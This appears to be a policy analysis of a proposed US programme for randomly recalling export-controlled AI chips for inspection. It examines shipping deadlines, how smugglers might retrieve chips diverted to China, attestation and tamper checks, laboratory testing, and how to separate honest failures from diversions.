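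A witness would give stronger protection. CNAS estimated that an inspection would take less than ten minutes of staff time, so an employee of the owner could watch it and take the chip straight back. If the office were nearby, the server might be running again the same day without a replacement chip. But if the witness also delivers the chip, there is no carrier's receipt to show where it came from. BIS could have the carrier deliver the chip under the owner's seal and let the witness open the parcel, but owners far from an office would have to travel more.

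Shavit also suggested a neutral inspection site, but US export controls have no obvious neutral party to run one. A private auditor or a laboratory in the host country could run it, and some owners would trust either more than an embassy. BIS would also have to trust the operator, and would want to supervise the work closely after the allegation of a "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro case. This option makes most sense where the host government has agreed to the programme and can help choose the site.

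The owner could instead keep the replacement permanently. This would require only one swap and would give inspectors weeks to examine a suspicious chip. But if the replacement came from a government stockpile, the agency would have had even more time to tamper with it. The replacement would therefore have to come sealed from the manufacturer, through the owner's normal supplier, at BIS's expense. BIS would also accumulate used chips that other owners would have just as much reason to distrust. It could sell them to buyers in the United States or use them in its own computers.

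For most owners, a sealed parcel and the right to send a witness should be enough. BIS could reserve replacements from the manufacturer for owners with a strong reason to refuse a returned chip. A data centre that handles government or medical records, for example, may have rules against reinstalling any equipment that has left its control. BIS would need to record these arrangements in the registry before the draw, so that an owner could not first claim such a rule after receiving a request.

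## The deadline, and whether a diverted chip could be brought back in time

An inspector who receives a chip by post has not seen where it was running, and its prompt arrival is only indirect evidence of that. If fetching a chip from China takes longer than the deadline allows, a chip that arrives on time was probably in the right country when BIS asked for it. This works well against a trader who sold the chip to a stranger, but much less well against a smuggler who knows where the chip is, since Shenzhen is only about four hours by air from Kuala Lumpur.

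### The deadline and the courier's receipt

In *How to Enforce The Chip Ban*, Schneider (2023), Tim Fist and the researcher Lennart Heim proposed random checks that a chip's registered owner still has it. They noted that controlled chips usually fit in a shoebox, which makes them easy to smuggle. Their small size also makes them easy to mail and to bring back.

In the postal version that CNAS worked out three months later, owners would send the chosen chips to one of 30 offices of the US Commercial Service, the Commerce Department's trade-promotion arm. They would have to do so quickly enough to show that the chips were already in the country, but CNAS did not say how many hours that meant. It assumed, without testing this, that sending a chip from China or Russia in time would be either easy to detect or too hard to arrange.

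Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip, so the owner meets the deadline by handing the parcel to the courier. A deadline for arrival would leave a smuggler less time, but it would also penalise honest owners for courier delays.

The courier's receipt matters because a short deadline alone would not stop an owner from posting a chip straight from China. FedEx advertises next-day delivery from its Guangzhou hub to southern India, and FedEx (2026) says some parcels from southern mainland China can reach Australia in two business days. The receipt shows where and when the carrier accepted the parcel, so BIS could see if a chip had been posted in Guangzhou. BIS should get the receipt directly from the carrier, because companies can forge shipping documents.

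But the receipt does not show where the chip was before the carrier accepted it. If somebody flew a chip into Kuala Lumpur in the morning and posted it that afternoon, the receipt would be genuine and would list Malaysia as the origin. A receipt for collection from the data centre's address would be slightly better evidence than one from a shop counter, but it would still show only that the chip had reached the building.

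Tracking records could also make honest owners look suspicious. In 2023 FedEx announced a flight from Ho Chi Minh City through Guangzhou and promised delivery from southern Vietnam to Singapore in one business day. An honest Vietnamese owner's parcel might therefore have a stop in China on its record. BIS would have to check where the journey began, and would probably want to specify a route that kept controlled chips out of China.

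### How long a retrieval would take

A return request names one chip, so a smuggler who has sent thousands to China needs to bring back only that one. The journey is short:

| Journey | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Shenzhen to Penang, direct flight | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur, direct flight | 4 hours 5 minutes |
| Between Hanoi and Shenzhen by road | 17 hours |
| Guangzhou to southern India by courier | Next day |
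| Southern China to Australia by courier | 2 business days at best |

FlightConnections' *Direct flights from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur* lists 36 flights a week as of May 2026, or about five a day. Shenzhen Airlines also flies to Singapore, Bangkok and Penang, according to the Shenzhen government. The road time is from Grunewald and Aird. A smuggler could therefore quickly return a chip to Singapore, Thailand or Malaysia, the three countries where Avellar and Grunewald would start the programme.

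Suppose it takes 16 hours to remove the chip, wait for a flight, clear customs and reach the courier. A four-hour flight brings the total to 20 hours, which would leave 28 hours to spare under a 48-hour deadline and four under a 24-hour deadline. The 16 hours is a guess, and some trips would take longer, but CNAS's assumption about logistics looks wrong for southern China and its neighbours.

It is more plausible that a diverted chip would miss the deadline if it had to travel farther. Brazil, another country under the November licence rule, is about a day from China by air. A chip in western China would also take longer to retrieve. China Southern Airlines' first service between Xinjiang and Malaysia ran twice a week, according to GDToday's *China Southern Airlines to open up Urumqi-Guangzhou-Kuala Lumpur route* (2025).

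Cost would not be much of an obstacle to bringing a chip back. In May 2025 Cheapflights listed return tickets between Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen from 901 ringgit, a little over $200. An H100 costs $40,000 to $50,000. If BIS requested 1 chip in 2,000 each year and the smuggler spent $2,000 on every retrieval, the cost would average about $1 a year per diverted chip.

People have already carried chips by hand. The Wall Street Journal found a Chinese student who took six Nvidia chips through Singapore customs for $600, Semafor reported. Those chips were going to China, whereas a retrieved chip would have to leave it. Tom's Hardware describes four people who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of data to train an AI model on rented Nvidia servers. Hard drives are ordinary luggage, however, and nobody has had a reason to bring a smuggled chip back for inspection because there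 is no recall programme.

CNAS also assumed that officials might notice a returning chip. Customs officers do sometimes catch smugglers. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reports that they found 72 AI servers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, in a shipment whose papers listed only computer parts. But one chip is much harder to spot than 72 servers, and Malaysian officers have less reason to look for AI chips entering the country than leaving it. Chinese officers would have little reason to intervene if their government supported the smuggling, as Grunewald and Aird assumed in their scenarios.

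A tray from one of Nvidia's rack-scale systems would be harder to bring back than a single card, because shipping freight takes longer and involves more paperwork than carrying a card in a suitcase. But an honest owner would have the same trouble getting the tray to an inspection office on time.

### Who could get a chip back

A small trader would often fail to get a diverted chip back in time. Semafor counted more than 70 distributors openly advertising Nvidia products in China, and many chips pass through several intermediaries before they reach a user, so the shell company that first bought a chip may not know who has it now. Even if it can find the user, that user would have to shut down a server and give up an expensive component to help a seller they may never deal with again.

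A front company that supplies a single Chinese buyer is in a much better position. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) recounts a case that The Information investigated. A Chinese company ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a Malaysian broker, who helped it set up a shell company in Malaysia. The broker also rented space in a Malaysian data centre and kept the chips there for some weeks in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. The chips then went to the company in China.

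If BIS had requested one of those chips after the move, the Chinese company could have looked up the serial number and removed the chip from its server. It would have had a strong reason to do so, because a missing chip could expose the broker and cut off further supplies. If the request had come in the first few weeks, the chip would still have been in Malaysia. BIS would therefore need to make some requests in the first weeks after a purchase and others later, after the chips could have been moved.

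Other cases fall between these two. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors accused a group that included an Nvidia manager of using a company called Flying Tiger as a false end user, according to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia senior manager caught up in alleged AI chip smuggling to China*. The group allegedly made it appear that Flying Tiger had enough data-centre space, got the order past a site inspection, and bought 130 servers. It then allegedly sent 40 to one Chinese customer and 34 to another before the authorities seized the rest. If the allegations are true, the group no longer had those 74 servers, but it knew which two customers to ask if it needed a chip back. They might have agreed if they wanted more servers.

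Smugglers with a regular route may also have people who could carry a chip back. In a Florida case, prosecutors told the court that a scheme fronted by a fake property company sent 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that the route ran through Thailand and Malaysia.

Random requests are most likely to reach large front companies, which are also the smugglers best able to retrieve a diverted chip. A small shell company would probably fail a request but would seldom receive one. If a front company that had diverted 6,400 chips could meet four out of five requests for them, its chance of exposure within a year would fall from about 96 per cent to about 47 per cent.

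Grunewald and Aird thought that random checks with a firm response to missing chips would make both kinds of smuggling extremely difficult to sustain. For fronts, this seems too optimistic unless BIS can make retrieval harder. Still, a front that wanted to produce chips on request would have to track every chip and sell only to buyers willing to return one at short notice, which would exclude it from much of the resale market.

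Some smugglers already look for hidden trackers, and they would probably prepare for return requests too. Reuters' *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025) reports that US authorities have hidden location trackers in certain shipments of AI servers, and that two resellers in China said they regularly searched diverted servers for them. In an American criminal case, one alleged conspirator told another to look carefully for a tracker.

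### Shorter deadlines and honest owners

BIS might need a deadline of about 12 hours to rule out a 20-hour trip from Shenzhen. Many honest owners could not meet it, because draining a busy server of its jobs can take longer than that and the nearest certified technician may be in another city. A remote data centre may also have no evening courier collection. If the nearest inspection office is across a border, customs can delay even a parcel that was sent promptly.

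Weekends and holidays also complicate a fixed deadline, because an embassy may close for both American and local holidays, and couriers quote many delivery times in business days. If BIS didn't count weekends, an owner with a two-day deadline who received a request on Friday afternoon would have until Tuesday afternoon. That would be fairer to honest owners but would give a smuggler four days. BIS could avoid sending requests just before weekends and holidays, but this would make the timing of each draw easier to predict.

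If BIS made 500 requests a year and 2 per cent of honest owners missed a 48-hour deadline, it would have about 10 innocent failures to investigate, compared with about 50 if 10 per cent missed a 12-hour deadline. These rates are only illustrative, but as the deadline gets shorter, the number of innocent failures could easily grow faster than the number of smugglers caught.

Dispatch times could help detect smuggling even without a shorter deadline. An owner with the chip on site will sometimes post it within a few hours, which a smuggler who has to fetch it from China can never do. If a large company took at least 15 hours to dispatch each of ten requested chips, BIS would have some reason to visit, though the company might just have slow procedures. Neither CNAS nor Avellar and Grunewald suggest using dispatch times this way.

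### Proof before posting

BIS could avoid much of this conflict by setting two deadlines. The owner would have an hour to prove that the chip was at its declared site, and then several days to post it. An hour is too short to fly a chip from Shenzhen to Malaysia. The second deadline would give honest owners time to finish a computing job, find a technician and deal with customs.

Avellar and Grunewald describe tools that BIS could use for this combination, though they do not propose it themselves. One tool combines attestation with location verification. It would work only for chips that are installed, connected to a network and equipped for it, so it could not check chips in storage.

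For other chips, an auditor could direct a live video call. Staff at the data centre would open the right rack, show the chip's serial number and hold up a code the auditor had just given them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest such calls for sites without fixed cameras and for following up suspicions. They rate the calls only moderately effective, because a company could stage the scene or use AI to fake the video. A small data centre might also have nobody on site at night, so the hour would have to fall within local working hours.

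The chip mailed to inspectors would still have to be the one that produced the remote attestation. When it arrived, inspectors could repeat the attestation to check this and examine the chip for physical tampering, which they could not do remotely.

### Requesting several chips, or collecting them in person

Another option is to request several chips from the same owner at once. If a smuggler has an 80 per cent chance of retrieving any one chip in time, and the chances are independent, the chance of retrieving all of five chips is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. This would be a serious problem for a smuggler whose chips had gone to five different customers, but much less of one if all five were in one Chinese data centre, because a single courier could carry them. The student in Singapore carried six chips in one trip.

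Grouping also means that fewer owners are inspected. If BIS drew 100 chips a year and asked for four more from the owner of each, it would still request 500 chips, but the chance that a shell company with 100 chips received any request would fall from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. Group requests therefore make most sense for large owners, who are more likely to have both the chips and the spares. This too extends the published proposals.

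The surest way to stop an owner from retrieving a diverted chip in time would be for an official to arrive at the data centre with the request and collect the chip there. Having an employee deliver it to the embassy would prove little more than having it posted, because the employee could have picked it up at the airport. But collecting it on site would bring back the travel costs and the need for the host government's permission. Grunewald and Fist reported in 2025 that a single US export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. BIS could send that officer to a few suspicious owners, but not on routine collections across the region.

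## Checking identity and looking for tampering

When a chip arrives on time, inspectors still have to check that it is the one BIS requested. A smuggler who can't get a chip back from China may send another under its serial number. Reading the label takes seconds but would not catch a prepared smuggler. To catch one, inspectors would usually have to switch the chip on, which takes more equipment than CNAS planned for in 2023.

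### Where a chip's identity is stored

The maker prints a serial number on each card or module. According to Nvidia's documentation for nvidia-smi, its tool for managing data-centre chips, software can read the same number electronically, along with a second unique identifier that is not on any label. Shavit notes that manufacturers often burn serial numbers into the chips themselves, so that inspectors can check them physically and digitally.

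Anyone who can read these numbers can also copy them. Attestation relies instead on a private key that stays inside the chip. Nvidia gives each H100 its own key during manufacture and issues a certificate for the matching public key. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it, and the inspector verifies the signature with the public key. The random number is new each time, so a recording of an earlier answer won't pass. The chip also reports a digital fingerprint of its firmware, which the inspector can compare with Nvidia's reference values.

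A valid certificate shows that Nvidia made the chip. To confirm that it is the requested chip, BIS would also need a record linking the certificate's public key to the chip's serial number in its registry. Nvidia could supply that record, but it would be best to include the public key in the registry from the start.

Attestation doesn't cover every controlled chip. Nvidia's attestation tools support the H100 and its successors but not the A100, and Shavit warned in 2023 that many of the chips already sold lacked the security features that remote checks need. For these older chips, inspectors would have to rely on the printed and electronic numbers, the chip's performance and its physical condition.

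Another weakness of the label is that it identifies the board, while the valuable part is the processor soldered to it. A genuine label therefore does not prove that the board still has its original processor.

### From the parcel to the X-ray machine

Staff would first photograph the parcel's packaging and any seals the owner had added, and compare them with the carrier's record. This would show where the carrier collected the parcel and might show whether somebody opened it on the way, but it would not identify the chip inside.

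Next, staff would read the printed serial number and look for scratches, glue, replaced screws or lettering that doesn't match genuine labels. This would catch honest mistakes and clumsy copies. However, modules arrive attached to a heat sink that hides the processor from the camera, and Lenovo tells technicians not to remove it.

Reading the identifier electronically would expose an owner who had only moved a label, but not one who had also changed the stored number. Inspectors can't take such data on trust, because sellers of counterfeit gaming cards have altered firmware to make an old card report the name of a newer model.

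Attestation is much harder to fake, because a different chip doesn't have the requested chip's private key. But a valid response gives little information about the rest of the board, and a chip that won't start can't respond.

In a performance test, inspectors would run standard calculations and measure the chip's speed, memory capacity and memory bandwidth (how fast it can read and write data). The results would reveal an older or cheaper chip passed off as an H100, but could not distinguish one H100 from another, because two healthy chips of the same model perform almost identically.

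Inspectors could examine a random subsample more closely. They could use a microscope to look for fresh solder, damaged coatings and signs that somebody had lifted a component. X-rays could reveal missing parts or extra wiring beneath the surface, although a metal heat sink obscures some of the image. Both methods depend on knowing what a genuine, untouched module looks like.

Neither CNAS nor Avellar and Grunewald measured how long these checks take. The times below are rough estimates for one plug-in card or module in an office that already has the equipment set up.

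| Check | Time per chip | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging and receipt | 2–5 minutes | Camera, access to the carrier's records |
| Printed label and visible condition | 3–5 minutes | High-resolution camera |
| Electronic identifier | 10–30 minutes, mostly to install the chip and start the server | Compatible server |
| Attestation | A few more minutes | The same server, with Nvidia's certificates and reference values |
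| Performance test | 15–30 minutes | The same server, with enough power and cooling for full load |
| Microscope and X-ray | Several hours | Laboratory equipment and a specialist |

### Ten minutes a chip

CNAS expected an inspection to take under ten minutes. It budgeted $10,000 for a high-resolution camera to look for tampering and a "simple plug-in scanner" to verify the chip's identifier, but did not specify how the scanner would work.

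Ten minutes is a reasonable time to check the packaging and label and look briefly at the chip's condition. It might also be enough to read a plug-in card electronically if a test machine were already running and could accept the card without restarting. It is too short to read most modules this way. An H100 module can draw up to 700 watts and fits only a special board, and a large server can take ten minutes to start. A tray from a GB200 rack also needs liquid cooling and the rack's own power supply, so few embassies could switch one on.

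Longer inspections would not be a serious problem. CNAS planned for one employee at each of 30 offices, each handling up to 1,000 inspections a year. At ten minutes per inspection, that would take each employee about 167 hours, or less than a tenth of a working year. An employee could spend an hour on every chip and still have half the working year left. Shavit also assumed 1,000 chips per inspector a year, which allows about two hours for each chip.

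Lack of practice would be a bigger problem. If BIS made 500 requests a year, an average office would see about 17 chips, or one every three weeks. Its employee would have few chances to learn what a genuine module looks like, let alone a good copy. BIS could have a small central team review the photographs and run the attestation over a secure connection, while office staff only unpack and connect the chip. The team would see the results for all 500 chips and could notice patterns that no single office would.

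### A moved serial number or a replica

Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone could move an identifier to a different chip or substitute a replica. They recommend attestation during on-site visits, but their steps for return requests mention only comparing serial numbers and identifiers with BIS's records. Inspectors have at least as much reason to use attestation on a returned chip, since the owner has had a day or two to prepare it.

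Moving identifiers between chips would especially help a front company. The cloud company that buys 8,000 chips and diverts 6,400 still has 1,600 genuine ones, any of which could stand in for a missing chip of the same model. The stand-in would start normally and pass a performance test. If inspectors read only its label, the exposure rate for this method could be close to zero. The stand-in would fail attestation because the requested chip, which holds the key, would still be in China.

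For chips that can't attest, BIS could keep detailed photographs of every module it examines. Small scratches and irregularities would reveal whether the same module came back under a second serial number. This would mainly catch owners with very few chips left. At 1 request per 2,000 chips, for example, the front company would receive about four requests a year and could present a different stand-in module for each.

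A replica can be anything from an empty shell to a cheaper processor in the right housing. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case were non-working copies and would have failed any test that required them to run. But a smuggler could send a non-working replica and blame the carrier for breaking it.

If a module no longer starts, inspectors could X-ray it and compare the image with one of a genuine module. An empty shell would lack the processor and the memory beside it. A genuine but broken module would contain both, but the X-ray might not show whether it was the one BIS had requested. BIS could ask Nvidia to examine the module, since the company might still be able to identify it.

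Repeated failures would also be informative. If 1 per cent of honest owners' chips arrived dead, and these failures were independent, the chance of an honest owner having three of four requested chips arrive dead would be only about 1 in 250,000. If that happened, BIS would have good reason to visit the owner, even if it could not identify any of the dead chips.

### Physical attacks on attestation

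Research published in 2025 showed that attestation is less reliable when a dishonest owner controls the server. That autumn, academic researchers described three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on security features in Intel and AMD server processors. Each attack required physical access to the server and equipment costing about $1,000 or less. Intel and AMD do not design these features to withstand such attacks.

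TEE.fail worked on recent processors from both companies. It recovered keys that the processors use to sign attestations, and showed that an attacker could use them to undermine assurances about AI work running on Nvidia chips in the same server. It did not extract the private key from an Nvidia chip, so it casts more doubt on claims about how a server protects its work than on an individual AI chip's proof of identity.

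An inspection office avoids much of this problem because it supplies the server. The owner sends only the chip and cannot alter the machine that runs the test. The one-hour proof from the data centre, suggested earlier as a defence against retrieval, is more exposed to the problem because the chip's response passes through the owner's equipment. BIS should treat that response as provisional until inspectors have repeated the test.

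A stolen private key would be a more serious problem, because whoever held it could sign responses in the chip's place from somewhere else. A correct signature would then no longer prove that the chip itself had responded. Shavit expects that an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat a chip's protections. BIS should therefore assume that a well-funded smuggler may eventually steal keys from some models, and keep some physical checks even for chips that attest correctly.

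### What counts as tampering

Investigators need to determine whether somebody altered the chip to hide its identity, to defeat a system that reports its location or use, or to raise performance that the maker had restricted. A data centre can also replace a cooler, repair a damaged board or install new firmware for ordinary reasons. Treating every such change as tampering would be unfair and would waste investigators' time.

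Hiding a chip's identity is the main concern as long as BIS does not rely on chips to report their own location. Shavit's proposal would also create a reason to tamper with usage records, but export enforcement does not yet depend on them.

Checking that performance is still restricted matters for models that Nvidia has slowed down to meet export rules. The A800 and H800, for example, were versions of the A100 and H100 for China that exchanged data with other chips more slowly. If an owner restored the full speed, the serial number and location could still be correct, so only a performance test or an examination of the firmware and hardware would reveal the change.

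Owners can sometimes reverse a change before inspection. Shavit warns that an owner might run old firmware without activity logging and install the approved version just before an inspector arrives. Checking the firmware fingerprint at the embassy would not reveal this. Shavit proposes having chips attest to their firmware remotely at earlier dates, which would also give inspectors a history to compare with the returned chip.

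### Whether tampering leaves marks

Shavit argues for physical inspection because most hardware attacks leave damage. An attacker may have to open the chip's package, remove material or attach new connections to reach protected circuits. Restoring the package exactly could be harder than the attack.

This argument is plausible for invasive attacks, but Shavit did not test how often inspectors would find the damage. Some attacks disturb or observe a chip without opening it. Others use altered hardware elsewhere in the server, which the owner can remove before sending the chip. The 2025 attacks on Intel and AMD processors are of this second kind and would leave the AI chip itself unmarked.

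Changes to software may leave no physical trace. Shavit cites Nvidia's limits on cryptocurrency mining, introduced on gaming cards in 2021, as an example of using firmware to restrict what a chip can do. By May 2022 the company NiceHash had released mining software that fully bypassed the limits. Owners could use it without altering their cards, so an inspector examining the cards under a microscope would have found nothing.

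Seals have a poor record against prepared attackers. In *Vulnerability Assessment of Security Seals* (1997), Johnston and Garcia of Los Alamos National Laboratory studied 94 seals from companies and the US government and defeated all of them with quick, cheap and simple methods. They found that a seal's price was a poor guide to its security. They also thought that small changes to many of the seals, or to how people used them, would greatly improve security.

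Despite those 94 defeats, seals on modules could still expose careless tampering or force smugglers to spend time defeating each one. Johnston and Garcia were specialists looking for the weakest point of each design, and many smugglers would be less skilled. But BIS should not treat an intact seal as proof that nobody has touched the chip.

Laboratories are better at finding crude counterfeits. In 2012 GAO reported that its investigators had bought 16 electronic parts online under a false company name, and that none was legitimate. Four carried part numbers that did not exist. Laboratory tests, including electron microscopy and X-ray analysis, identified the other twelve as suspected counterfeits and showed that sellers had re-marked them with the numbers and logos of genuine parts.

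GAO's results do not give a detection rate, because the investigators did not mix known counterfeits with genuine parts to see how many the laboratory would miss. Puschner and colleagues ran a test closer to this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). Some members of the team secretly made small alterations to the design files for four real chips, and the others looked for them by comparing the files with electron-microscope images of the chips. They found 37 of the 40 alterations. The three they missed were all in the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features.

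A return programme could not easily match that high detection rate. The researchers had to grind the chips down to photograph their circuits, so an owner could not get a working chip back. They also had complete design files to compare with the images. Nvidia's H100 has much smaller features than any chip in the study, and an owner is more likely to alter the board, firmware or packaging than the circuits. The study is some evidence that a good reference makes small changes easier to find, but BIS can't use it to estimate what share of altered AI chips an embassy employee would catch.

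In 2023, Baker reached a similar conclusion about the state of the technology. Baker's list of preparations for an AI treaty included developing secure and affordable ways to verify hardware once inspectors had access to it. Even if a well-designed sample includes an altered chip, inspectors still need a method for recognising the alteration.

Lawful repairs make tampering harder to recognize because they also leave new solder and replaced components. Inspectors would raise false alarms if they treated every sign of rework as evidence of smuggling. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China were repairing export-controlled Nvidia chips, one of which handled up to 500 a month. Someone who can replace faulty parts on a chip module has many of the skills needed to alter it.

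BIS could measure how often its inspectors catch fakes by hiding known fakes among the parcels. Inspectors should not know which parcels are tests or when they will arrive. If they caught all 20 planted fakes of one kind, BIS could be 95 per cent confident that they catch at least 86 per cent of such fakes. To show a rate of at least 95 per cent with the same confidence, they would have to catch 59 out of 59. BIS would need a separate test for each important kind of substitution, since inspectors who reliably catch empty shells may still miss moved identifiers.

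Such tests can reveal high failure rates. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Looking for weapons in luggage is different from inspecting chips, but the airport staff did it every day. An embassy employee who examines a chip every three weeks might not do better without good equipment and regular tests.

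Sending a random 10 per cent of chips to a laboratory would help BIS discover kinds of fakes that its ordinary inspections miss, but it would do less to raise the overall exposure rate. If ordinary inspection catches 30 per cent of copies and the laboratory catches all of them, the rate would rise only from 30 to 37 per cent. Attestation on every chip that supports it would usually be a better first investment, with laboratory places reserved for randomly selected chips and those that gave odd results.

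### A record made at the factory

Many of these checks involve comparing the hardware with what the factory produced. An inspector who finds a patch of different solder has to know whether the factory used it on that model. If a component is unfamiliar, the inspector has to know whether Nvidia changed suppliers halfway through production. A reference for each version of the model would let inspectors answer these questions and spot replicas more easily.

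To catch a moved identifier, BIS needs a record of each chip that includes at least the printed serial number, the electronic identifier and the public key used in attestation. Close-up photographs could add small surface features that are hard to reproduce. If the manufacturer recorded all of this before the first sale, no owner could have altered the chip beforehand.

Authorised repairers would have to update the record whenever they replaced a board or moved a processor, reporting the new combination of identifiers and photographing the work. Otherwise an honest owner's repaired chip might look like a substitute. A smuggler could also present an alteration as a repair, so BIS would need to restrict who could make these entries.

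For chips already in use, Nvidia could provide serial numbers and public keys from its records, but it may not have photographs of every module. BIS could photograph each chip at its first inspection and compare it with those images at later ones, but this would not reveal earlier alterations. At one request per 2,000 chips a year, few chips would be inspected twice. Photographs taken at the factory would therefore be far more useful than photographs taken during inspections.

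### Chips that already pass through a laboratory

The US government's January rule on sales of H200 AI chips to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires an independent testing laboratory in the United States to review every shipment before it leaves the country. The chips are made in Asia, so they have to detour across the Pacific for this review.

The laboratory must confirm that the exporter described the chips accurately. BIS lists four measurements in particular: total processing performance (which combines a chip's calculating speed with the size of the numbers it handles), memory bandwidth, the speed of connections to other chips, and the amount of memory in the package. To qualify for the new policy, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

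The laboratory may test a representative sample from each batch instead of every chip. It chooses the sample itself, so the exporter can't pick the chips most likely to pass. The exporter then sends the laboratory's certificate to BIS before shipment.

BIS set strict conditions for a laboratory's independence. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, and no company based in China or certain other restricted countries may control it. It may not have a financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else in the sale, and may earn only its testing fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters that used it then lose access to the more favourable licensing policy until they find a replacement.

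BIS said the testing was meant to verify the product's "performance and security", but the rule is narrower. It requires the laboratory to confirm technical capabilities and functions, but not to record serial numbers, verify attestation keys or look for tampering. There is less reason to do these checks on a chip straight from the manufacturer than on one that has spent two years with an unknown owner.

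Security may not have been the only reason for the detour. Nvidia said in February that its first licence for H200 sales to China required an inspection in the United States and a 25 per cent duty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026). *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that bringing the chips into the country lets the government collect the duty despite the constitutional ban on taxing exports. If so, the government had a financial reason to accept the cost and delay, and it would not have that reason for chips recalled from Malaysia.

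The arrangement began slowly. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that "very few" H200s had been shipped to China so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In the quarter that ended on 26 July, shipments to China of the chip family that includes the H200 brought in less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's $89 billion data-centre revenue (Nvidia, 2026). That is less than $890 million, or fewer than about 22,000 chips at $40,000 each.

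*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that a limited number of chips were arriving for ByteDance and Tencent. Most of each company's US-licensed allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China. If exporters followed the rule, laboratories had reviewed every shipment, though not necessarily every chip.

The slow start is weak evidence about the testing, since Beijing was restricting imports for its own reasons. No public account appears to name the laboratories or give their results, so it is unclear how many chips they tested, how long the work took or whether any shipment failed. The rule shows that the US government can make independent testing a condition of an AI chip sale and that Nvidia will accept the condition, but not that a laboratory can recognise a chip altered by a smuggler.

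BIS could still build on the arrangement to create the reference record that later inspections need for chips whose first buyers are in China. While the chips are at the laboratory, staff could scan every serial number, record every public key and photograph each module, even if they tested the performance of only a sample. Chips going to other destinations could undergo similar checks at the factory or at a server builder, without passing through the United States.

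The same laboratories could examine the subsample of returned chips. They should already have servers that can run an H200, and BIS has rules to keep them independent of the companies whose chips they test. They would need to add any microscopes, X-ray equipment and specialists in counterfeit parts they lacked. The owner would be without the chip for longer than the day or two CNAS promised, so BIS would have to lend a replacement or pay for the delay.

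## When a chip is missing or fails inspection

Honest owners will fail some inspection requests, so BIS needs a way to tell them from smugglers before it punishes anyone. Avellar and Grunewald would respond to a missing, late or tampered chip with an investigation or a site visit. They do not rank these failures by seriousness, though each can have an innocent explanation.

| Outcome | Innocent explanation | Guilty explanation | What to check first |
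|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | The request went to an old address | The owner was a shell company and has closed | Company register, data-centre operator |
| Late arrival | No technician, or a customs delay | Someone fetched the chip from China | When and where the carrier accepted it |
| Wrong chip | The technician removed its neighbour | The owner sent a stand-in | Whether the right chip follows the same day |
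| Damaged label | Heat or wear | Someone moved the label | Electronic identifier and attestation |
| Signs of alteration | An authorised repair | Someone hid the chip's identity or removed a limit | Repair records |
| Dead chip | An ordinary fault, or damage in the post | The owner sent a replica and blamed the carrier | X-ray, or examination by the manufacturer |

BIS should ask for an explanation immediately, before a dishonest owner has time to prepare one. If an owner reports a loss or sale only after receiving the request, BIS should still record a failure, because otherwise any smuggler could avoid one by claiming the chip was lost or sold.

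### Four diversions among 54 failures

Suppose BIS makes 5,000 requests a year from a registry of 10 million chips, and smugglers have diverted 10,000 of those chips (0.1 per cent), the number CNAS wanted the programme to detect. Five of the requests would be for diverted chips. With an exposure rate of 80 per cent, inspectors would catch four. If 1 per cent of the other 4,995 requests failed because of loss, bad records or delay, that would add about 50 innocent failures. Only 4 of the 54 failures, or about 7 per cent, would be real diversions.

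A much higher proportion of failures would be real if smuggling were more common. If the registry included all of the roughly 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate, about 186 of 234 failures would be real. A new registry would omit many of those chips, so the true proportion would probably be lower.

The 1 per cent rate for innocent failures is a guess. The true rate depends partly on how quickly owners report breakdowns. CNAS assumed that about 5 per cent of chips break down each year. If owners take two weeks to report a breakdown, about 0.2 per cent of registered chips will be broken or already replaced at any time. If they take three months, the figure rises to 1.25 per cent, which is more than the 1 per cent allowed for all innocent failures in the example.

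### A second, larger request

BIS could separate the two groups by asking each of the 54 owners for ten more chips, chosen at random. If each of an honest owner's chips has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that two or more of the ten fail is only 0.4 per cent. A front company that has diverted 80 per cent of its chips would almost certainly have at least two failures, even if inspectors miss one diverted chip in five.

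If all four guilty owners had diverted that much, BIS could expect to flag all four in the second round, along with an average of only 0.2 honest owners. This would take 540 more requests, about a tenth of the year's total.

A second request is less effective against an owner who has diverted only a few chips. The chance of at least two failures is 96 per cent if half the chips are gone, but only 22 per cent if a tenth are. So BIS should still find out what happened to the first chip, even if the next ten pass.

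Innocent failures can also occur together. A company that lawfully sold most of its chips and forgot to report the sale would fail most of the second round. BIS would have to contact the buyer to check whether the sale was real. For an owner with only 16 chips, sending in ten would halt most of its work, so a site visit would be fairer.

A smuggler might bring ten chips back from China as easily as one, so an official could collect the second batch of chips in person from the most suspicious large owners.

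### From an investigation to a ban on purchases

CNAS's 2023 proposal allows for an investigation or a site visit, and BIS could also issue a temporary denial order if the owner may want to buy more controlled chips. The investigation would also cover earlier owners, since one of them may have diverted the chip and invented the sale to the company now in the registry.

A temporary denial order can stop a company from buying any goods covered by US export rules. According to eCFR's *Temporary denials*, BIS can obtain one without a hearing by showing that it is needed to prevent an "imminent violation". A likely violation can count as imminent even if BIS can't say when it will happen. BIS can point to an earlier violation that was significant, deliberate, covert or likely to recur, rather than technical or negligent.

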